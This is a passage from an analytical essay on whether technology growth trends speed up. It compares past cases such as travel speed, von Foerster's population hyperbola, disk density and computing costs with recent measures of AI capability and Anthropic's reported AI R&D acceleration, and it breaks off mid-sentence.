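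The acceleration has therefore continued in the speed of the largest AI machines, but not in computing per dollar, the measure behind Kurzweil's law. If the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer stopped growing and nothing else changed, its performance would double every 30 months instead of every 9.

If the current trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 would use 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, and its hardware would cost $200 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* judges that enough chips and money will likely be available, given the growth in chip production and commitments such as the $500 billion Stargate project. Power is the harder constraint, because 9 gigawatts is 30 times what Colossus needed. Companies may have to split each training run among supercomputers in several places.

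## Top travel speed and world population, two curves extrapolated to infinity

Nagy and colleagues gave little weight to the dates when their computing curves became infinite, but other forecasters have taken such dates more seriously. In 1961 a rocket engineer extrapolated the speeds of the fastest vehicles and projected near-infinite speeds by 1982. A few months earlier, three researchers had fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population is the best-known test of a hyperbolic forecast, though it is not a measure of technology. Both dates have passed, but some of the earlier predictions from each curve were very good.

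### Orbital speed by 1957

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles against time. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the Air Force wanted to know what kinds of aircraft to fund, because a new type took decades to design and deliver. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at 6.8 km/h in 1903 and 60 km/h two years later. The record passed 1,000 km/h in 1947 and reached 1,215 km/h in 1953.

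The planners extended the curve and concluded that a vehicle would reach orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in late 1957 and escape Earth's gravity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

Aircraft speeds alone could not have produced that forecast:

- Growth from 1905 to 1953: 1,215 ÷ 60 ≈ 20x, or 4.3 doublings in 48 years
- Doubling time: 11 years
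- Growth still needed for orbit: 28,000 ÷ 1,215 ≈ 23x, or 4.5 doublings
- Date of orbital speed at the old rate: about 2003

Reaching orbit by 1957 meant doubling top travel speed every 11 months. The planners' curve was steep enough for this because it combined several kinds of vehicle, as G. Harry Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) describes. Trains went from 16 km/h in 1830 to 206 km/h in 1905, doubling in speed about every 20 years, and aeroplanes then improved almost twice as fast. The speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off near its practical limit, but a faster kind replaced it, so the combined record kept bending upward. Long records of computing speed bend upward for the same reason.

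The next vehicle, the rocket, already existed in 1953. Germany's V-2 had flown at more than 5,000 km/h during the Second World War, and rockets needed to become only about five times faster to reach orbit. That makes the forecast less remarkable than it looks next to the aircraft record. Stine wrote his account after Sputnik, and he says the planners drew the curve to convince people that the Air Force should get moving on space flight, so it's hard to know how firmly they believed the date.

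Still, experts who relied on their own judgement did much worse. The introduction to Stine's essay collects some of their forecasts. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. In early 1958 *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited Earth in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

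### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Stine had worked on rockets at White Sands, a US missile range, and later helped a company choose research projects. He noticed that the speed curve bent upward even on a logarithmic chart. It still bent upward when he also stretched the later part of the time axis, which can turn a hyperbola into a straight line. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and thought this forecast might be too conservative.

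He admitted that he had no idea how anyone would do it, but he expected a breakthrough within a few years because the curve required one. His other curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

The crewed speed record has not changed since May 1969, when Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h on its way back from the Moon. Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, and NASA put its top speed at 39,692 km/h, 210 km/h below the record (Sowetan's *Artemis astronaut says heat shield suffered some charring on re-entry*, 2026). The day before the landing, NASA had said the capsule would not break the record, because engineers had reduced its speed to protect the heat shield (La Nación's *Artemis II no romperá el récord de velocidad de Apollo 10*).

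The mission's pilot, Victor Glover, later said that the onboard screens had shown Mach 38.89. Using the speed of sound at sea level, about 1,235 km/h, that converts to 48,021 km/h, which would be a record. But sound travels more slowly in the cold upper atmosphere. If the speed of sound there was 1,020 km/h, which is plausible, Mach 38.89 is almost exactly NASA's figure.

The top speed of crewed travel grew about 33-fold from 1953 to 1969 and then stopped growing. Gravity is part of the reason, because a capsule falling back to Earth from the Moon or beyond arrives at about 40,000 km/h, almost regardless of its starting distance. Beating Apollo 10's speed by a wide margin would take a flight to another planet or much more powerful engines, and nobody has yet funded either.

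Uncrewed probes have gone much faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h in 2024, according to Felton's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?* It gained that speed by falling towards the Sun after several passes by Venus. The figure is relative to the Sun, which Earth itself orbits at about 107,000 km/h. Another solar probe, Helios 2, reached about 250,000 km/h in 1976, so the record has doubled about every 33 years on average. The Parker probe's speed is less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

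Infinite speed was never possible, because no object can travel faster than light. Accelerating a 100-tonne ship to even 99.99% of the speed of light would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a thousand years. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, made a similar point and dismissed Stine's trends as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories".

That objection applies just as well to the Air Force's curve, which predicted correctly. In 1953 the faster vehicle was already flying, and the planners were extrapolating how quickly it would improve, but Stine's 1961 forecast required a successor to the rocket that nobody had invented. When Broderick asked him about the forecast in the 1990s, Stine stood by it and replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

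### An equation for world population

The population forecast appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

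N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the date in years.

They began with an assumption about growth. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They therefore made the growth rate rise with population:

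growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

where a and k are constants to fit to the data. Solving this equation gives hyperbolic growth, with k as the exponent in the formula. The best fit was k = 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to the population.

The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of 7%. The end date was also fairly stable. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it within 300 years using the data of his time, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, so they named a particular Friday for show. Von Foerster was also a stage magician, according to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026).

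Many readers took the paper as a joke. The team did not expect an infinite number of people, and used the result to argue for birth control. But they defended the mathematics when other researchers wrote to *Science* to call it absurd. Some people used the forecast as evidence. Head Topics reports that a chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. In 1971 the equation was used in a US Supreme Court abortion case to argue that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

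### Three good decades

The actual populations below are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 0.92 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 1.12 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 3.4 |

The formula stayed within about 12% of the actual population for more than 30 years. The historian Alan MacEachern noted that it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993 (UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026)). Population had been ahead of the formula before then, and the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*).

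The formula was thus at its most accurate just as it was about to fail. At the start of 1994 its error was under 1%, smaller than at any time since the paper came out. But the two lines were crossing at very different slopes. The formula had population growing 3% a year by then, and actual growth was about 1.5%. Doubling times reveal the problem much earlier:

| Period | Doubling time of the formula | Actual doubling time |
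|---|---|---|
| 1960–1975 | 41 years | 35 years |
| 1975–2000 | 27 years | 42 years |
| 2000–2020 | 10 years | 56 years |

Population at first grew faster than the formula, and it then took almost two decades of slower growth to lose that lead. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have seen good agreement into the 1990s, although the acceleration had ended in the 1960s.

The formula's accuracy in those decades is also weak evidence that growth would follow a hyperbola, because an exponential would have done about as well for the 40 years after 1960 and far better after that. In 1960 the formula's growth rate was about 1.5% a year. Applying that rate every year from the actual 1960 population gives estimates that are 7% too low in 1975, 12% too low in 2000 and 7% too low in 2020.

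Basic biology showed that the curve had to end, although its fit to the data did not. Population cannot grow faster than people have babies, even if nobody dies. Countries with very high birth rates have had about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, which caps growth at 5% a year. The formula passes 5% in 2007. By 2020 it requires more than 14%, or a baby roughly every two years from every woman of childbearing age. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that critics objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast populations can grow. A forecaster in 1960 could have known that the curve would fail by about 2007, though not that population growth would start to slow within a few years.

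### More people, more ideas, fewer children

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a two-step explanation for the long acceleration. First, once someone has a useful idea, everyone can use it, so a world with twice as many people should produce new technology about twice as fast. Second, for most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer, so population rose in line with technology. Together, these steps make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is very nearly what von Foerster's team had found.

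Kremer supported this by comparing places that lost contact with one another when seas rose after the last ice age. Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology by about 1500, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Other differences between these places could explain some of that ranking, but the ranking still suggests that the close fit of the population curve is more than a coincidence.

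The second step stopped working in the 1960s, when better technology made people richer without making families larger. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven the boom by keeping more children alive, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). As fewer children died, families had fewer of them, and contraception and the move to cities also reduced births. HuffPost Greece's *Doomsday* adds education to the causes.

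The population growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, so it rose while deaths fell and births stayed high. But the death rate cannot fall below zero, and most of the gain from saving children's lives comes only once, much like the gain from connecting people to the internet for the first time. The biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, a few years after von Foerster's data ended.

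Von Foerster's team calculated that stopping population growth would require roughly halving the birth rate, and suggested measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly for reasons other than such measures. Population has kept growing because death rates have also fallen and the world still has many young people. Origo reports that the latest UN projections show population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084. That is less than a third above its 2020 level, so world population may never double again.

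Kremer's first step may still hold even though the second has failed. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could restart the feedback by turning money into researchers. Growth would then depend on how much research each dollar spent on AI produces and how much of the resulting wealth is reinvested in AI, rather than on how many children people have.

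## Measures of AI capability that have sped up since 2024

Several measures of AI capability began improving faster in 2024, and the outcome is still unknown. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every three to four months since then, compared with every seven months before that. A broader index of test scores has risen nearly twice as fast as it did before. Neither measure clearly shows that progress is still speeding up. The main evidence for continued acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, which has kept much of it secret.

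### METR's doubling times since March 2025

METR has published several doubling times for the 50% horizon, fitted to different stretches of data.

| Published | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| January 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
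| November 2026 | up to September 2026, old and new tasks | about 3.6 months |

The first figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For the next three, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and rescored 14 of its 33 models. It left out some models that were no longer available, needed a different setup, or had been far behind the frontier. Most of the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals.

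The three January figures differ mainly in the year each fit starts, so the falling numbers in the first four rows don't necessarily mean that the doubling time kept shrinking. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, a year later. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out that flat year.

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error that had raised its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The correction hardly affects the trend, as the doubling time measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.6 goes from 91 days to 94.

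The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which METR badly needed. The best models could already do almost all of the January set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 3.6-month figure and cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

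METR's new fit gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the fit starts in 2024, that is longer than January's estimate of 2.9 months. If it starts in 2023, that is shorter than January's 4.3 months, but some shortening was expected because the flat year has less weight in a longer series. The difference may also be within the noise. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, put growth since 2024 at about 10x a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months, whereas METR's January estimate of 2.9 months (89 days) would mean 17x a year.

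A rougher check is to compare individual models, taking a work week as 40 hours.

| From | To | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 4.0 months |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 4 minutes to 4 minutes | no growth |
| Claude 3 Opus | o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 2.7 months |
| o1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 minutes to 12 hours | 3.4 months |
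| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 12 to about 40 hours | 4.0 months |

Since March 2024, the doubling time has, if anything, grown longer. The last two rows are very uncertain because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. Without that model, the doubling time from o1 to GPT-6 Astra is 3.6 months.

The tasks may also partly explain the fast growth of 2024, because most of the jump from Claude 3 Opus to o1 falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Their finding can't explain the growth since o1, which started at 40 minutes, above that range, and has been nearly twice as fast as the old trend.

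The strongest evidence that the doubling time is still shrinking comes from horizons at an 80% success rate. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. At that rate, the horizon doubled about every two and a half months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The forum commenter tdko had also read 4 hours off the *AI 2027* graph, but for the end of 2025, so that forecast was only a few months early.

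The horizon's doubling time since 2024 has been about half what it was before. Whether it has kept shrinking since then depends on the choice of success rate, models and start date.

### Reasoning models as a second trend

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration formally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

- **The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, which combines many tests into one score, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests.
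- **METR's 50% time horizon**, on a logarithmic scale.
- **A mathematics index** that Epoch built from several sets of problems, ranging from school competitions to research mathematics.
- **An index based on WeirdML V2**, a test in which a model has to write working machine-learning programs in at most five attempts.

The two indices that Epoch built for the study use a formula much like METR's:

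chance of a right answer = σ(a · (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch set the scale of the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Equal gains in ability multiply the odds of answering a given question correctly by equal factors, so a straight line on this scale corresponds to a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The score itself has no meaningful doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary, so its growth can only be measured in points per year.

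Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line with at most one kink, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upward, from a very slight bend to a hyperbola. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalises a curve that follows past data closely but forecasts badly.

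On the first three measures combined, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher than other models of their time and then improved two to three times as fast. Separate lines can reproduce both the jump and the new slope, while a line with a kink can become steeper but cannot jump, and a smooth curve has to spread the change over several years. Separate lines also don't need a single changeover date, which helps because companies sold both kinds of model for a while.

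Long-run computing trends steepened in much the same way, when a technology that was improving faster overtook the old one. Each changeover raises the growth rate only once, so a further increase requires either another changeover or faster progress in reasoning models.

Epoch's result is less decisive than its earlier one for training compute, where the hyperbola clearly did worse. On any one of the three measures, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the separate lines, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The forecasts also covered short periods. The first forecast for METR's horizon used data up to January 2024.

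The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained models for tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

That exception points to a limit of the other three measures, which consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers improve models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method is much harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

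METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models' judgement lags behind their coding. Measuring how fast their judgement is improving would take several rounds of the same tasks.

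Reinforcement learning may be another case of catch-up growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the horizon's growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A method that uses 1% of a budget can grow a hundredfold before it uses all of it, and then only as fast as the budget grows. By November 2026, METR's figures showed no clear sign of the slowdown.

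### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is slightly lower. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, which makes the two measures comparable.

| Period | Points per year | Equivalent doubling time of the horizon |
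|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 7.5 months |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | about 15 | 4.0 months |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | about 14 | 4.3 months |

The equivalents are close to METR's own figures, but this is weak confirmation because the rule comes from models that appear in both datasets. However, the ECI covers many more tests than METR's tasks, and it also shows one change of rate followed by steady growth.

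OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That rate equals a doubling every 3.7 months and is 17% above Epoch's, a difference small enough that it could come from the choice of models or tests.

### A second speed-up inside Anthropic

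Anthropic's own data show a much larger change. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR access to internal test scores, training data and staff over 11 weeks. METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

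METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes the first reasoning models. If the result is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up twice in about two years, which would be expected if growth is superexponential but not if the trend changed only once, in 2024. Growth in hard-disk density also sped up twice in the 1990s before slowing.

Much of the evidence depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. They finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had reported a speed-up of 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes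 the report as grounds for alarm, but he accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate.

A few points at the end of a series can mislead, as AlphaGo Zero did for training compute. Outsiders can't check for that here because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

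The cause of the speed-up matters more for forecasting than its size. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's researchers using AI, mostly as an assistant. If that is correct, better models speed up the work on their successors, and the rate could keep rising. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

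Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Naam instead thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right, and METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But if AI assistance alone had doubled the speed of progress, OpenAI should show some effect too, since its researchers also use agents heavily, and its index shows little. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI's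 16.4 points come from a period without an equally long baseline.

METR also notes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline years. But automating more of the research could speed progress up again. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

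The 1.9x figure is also close to a point Anthropic has defined for itself, at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

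### Success rates on real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike most research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents working without help finished tasks from the company's own research.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing METR's success curve through both rates for each month gives a rough horizon for that month. The two groups of tasks sit at 2.8 and 5.7 hours on the curve, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

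| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows differ because the agents improved most on the longest tasks. Doubling a task's length halved the agent's odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October. When the odds fall more slowly as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon rises much more than the 80% horizon.

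The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data because the calculation extrapolates a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the last success rate had been 33% instead of 35%, the October figure would be 24 minutes rather than 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. By these estimates, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete half the time has grown almost as fast as METR's trend, but the length it can complete 80% of the time may have grown far more slowly.

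Naam bases his argument on the horizon at the 80% success level, which he puts at about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times as high as the Google figure and 33 times as high as the OpenAI figure. By this comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

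Naam acknowledges that a gap in level does not refute the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Part of the gap was also expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant area might finish the same task up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates are presumably based on people who know the work, so the unexplained gap may be only three- or fourfold.

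His claim about growth is more serious. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If research horizons take a year or more to double, the acceleration since 2024 has mostly been in test performance.

Five months is a short period, though, and the tasks may have changed during it. OpenAI's data cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, and people assign harder work as agents improve. The kind of work matters too. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers moved from the easier kinds of work to the harder ones, the measured horizon could stay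 flat while the agents improved. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but has to replace the tasks when they become too easy.

OpenAI's researchers have also been using agents much more. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Rising use shows that researchers find agents valuable even with the current failure rates, but not that research is progressing faster.

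### The price of a fixed capability

Another measure of AI progress is how cheaply a model can do what only the best models could do before. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which any model reached each of several performance levels on different tests. The price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by a median of 50x a year, a halving every 2.1 months. In data since January 2024 alone, the median was 200x a year, a halving every 1.6 months. Both rates are faster than the rate at which sequencing costs fell in their best year.

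Price declines vary widely around the median, from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The recent figure may also be faster because of which performance levels entered the data. The first model to reach a new level is often expensive, and cheaper ones follow within months, so a price series tends to fall fastest at the start. Sequencing costs also fell fastest when the new machines arrived.

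Price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. A reasoning model that charges a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens costs the same per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) instead compared the cost of running whole tests, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

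## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they imply for AI agents

In all nine finished cases below, the doubling time stopped shrinking and later lengthened. Three still ended up growing faster than before the speed-up, five did not, and one is unclear. The table gives halving times for falling costs and, in brackets, the number of doublings in each fast phase.

| Measure | Before | Fastest | After | Fast phase | Main cause | Later rate against the original |
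|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training compute | 21 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 months | 5 years (18) | Rising spending, catch-up | Faster |
| Cost of a human genome | 20 months | 4.9 months | 33 months | 4 years (10) | New machines | Slower |
| Disk density | 37 months | 11 months | 25 months, then over 9 years | 11 years (9) | New read heads | Slower |
| US internet traffic | 12 months | 3.7 months | 12 months, then about 18 | 2 years (7) | New users of the web | Same, then slower |
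| Fibre capacity | 24 months | 7 months | 36 months | 4 years (7) | Many colours per fibre | Unclear |
| Processor performance | 37 months | 20 months | 40 months, then up to 8 years | 17 years (10) | Simpler instructions, faster clocks | Slower |
| Microprocessor prices | 23 months | 8 months | 16 months | 7 years (10) | Competition, better designs | Faster |
| Cost of computing since 1850 | over 100 years | 11 months | about 30 months | 61 years (41) | Successive technologies | Faster |
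| Speed of crewed travel | 11 years | 38 months | no growth since 1969 | 16 years (5) | Rockets | Slower |
| AI agents' time horizon | 7 months | 3 to 4 months | not yet known | 2.5 years so far (9) | Several, in dispute | Not yet known |

The table's 24-month doubling time for fibre capacity is an average that includes the telecom boom, so capacity may have grown more slowly before the boom than after it. The last figure for the cost of computing covers only AI hardware. For microprocessors, the official price index shows a much slower rate in the later period than the table does.

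A slowdown after the peak is weak evidence on its own. Any series whose growth rate varies has a fastest stretch, and growth on either side of it is slower by definition. The last column is a fairer test, because a technology's growth could settle at any pace after a burst.

### Four outcomes

Training compute is the best example of a faster exponential that held. Around 2010, its doubling time fell from 21 months to about six, and it has stayed close to that since, apart from a few years when some huge game-playing systems made it look shorter. In a similar but smaller change, the time between generations of Intel's processors fell once, from 2.9 years to 1.9, and stayed there for about 20 years.

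Sequencing costs and crewed travel had a burst followed by a plateau, though the gains from the burst lasted.

Internet traffic returned to its old growth rate almost immediately. Growth in processor performance and disk density also slowed to its old rate, then fell below it. For disks, this slowdown took years. In 2008, disk density was still growing faster than in the 1970s and 1980s, so anyone classifying disks then would have grouped them with training compute.

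The cost of computing fell at an accelerating rate over many decades because new technologies replaced old ones. Top travel speed rose at an accelerating rate for the same reason, but this ended with the rocket because no faster vehicle for people followed it.

### Which causes predicted the outcome

The cause of a speed-up was a better guide to what came next than the shape of the curve. Growth eventually slowed in every case where the cause was a new technique. But the fast phase lasted 4 years for sequencing and 17 for processors, so no one could have predicted when it would end from the cause alone.

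The end of catch-up growth is easier to predict if someone can measure the remaining gap. In 1975, Moore worked out how much wasted space remained on a chip and predicted that yearly doubling would end. Around 2000, disk makers could have made a similar forecast by comparing the densities of drives on sale with those achieved in their laboratories.

Growth from rising spending has held up well so far because AI developers began with a tiny share of the world's computing power. That share cannot exceed 100%, so this source of growth has a limit.

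Some of the apparent speed-ups came partly from the measurements. Intel's shrinking profit margins made chip technology seem to improve faster than it did, and UUNet counted its network capacity as traffic. Such a speed-up can disappear without any change in the technology.

These explanations all rely on hindsight. In a 2014 survey of computing trends for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber blamed the 2011 floods in Thailand for the pause in falling disk prices. That was a reasonable guess, but density growth had slowed before the floods and never recovered. They also note that Kurzweil's 2005 book took its projection of clock speeds up to 2016 from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap. Clock speeds stalled in 2004, so the industry had failed to predict a change only two years away.

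All four causes may be at work in AI agents. Reasoning models are a new technique, and reinforcement learning may be catching up as it takes a larger share of computing budgets. Developers are also spending more on training, and the difficulty of METR's tasks rises unevenly with their length. None of these is a reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. AI that speeds up AI research would be, but no case in the table closely matches it.

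### Nine cases, but fewer independent ones

The table includes only technologies that sped up, so it can't show whether the speed-up had anything to do with the later slowdown. MIRI's survey suggests that technologies often slow down without speeding up first. For example, the capacity of DRAM, a computer's main memory, doubled every 18 months for 20 years, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. Some of the slowdowns in the table may therefore be the result of technologies maturing. The survey isn't a random sample either, because Muehlhauser and Rieber chose examples to show that not all trends in computing are exponential.

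Several of the nine cases also share a cause. Disk density, fibre capacity and microprocessor prices all improved fastest between 1994 and 2002, and progress in processors slowed in 2003. Their makers sold to many of the same customers during the same boom, and all depended on demand for computers, so these four cases are closer to one or two independent observations. Sequencing and travel are more clearly separate.

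Whether growth appears to be speeding up or slowing down can also depend on the period measured. Training compute looked stalled in 2020 but had started growing again by 2023. For AI agents, METR's estimated doubling time is less than half as long if the series starts in 2024 instead of 2019.

Counting doublings instead of years makes the cases easier to compare. The fast phase lasted between 5 and 10 doublings for seven of the nine measures. The time horizon has doubled about nine times since March 2024, from 4 minutes to about 40 hours, so its fast phase has not yet outlasted the ones that ended. Ten doublings is not a limit, though, and training compute went well past it.

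### How wrong exponential forecasts usually are

Extrapolation looks better in a larger sample. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected costs for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, most of them chemicals. For each year in the data, they forecast later costs using only the previous six years, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

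In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a forecast starts from the latest cost and not from a line through all the past ones. The expected error is

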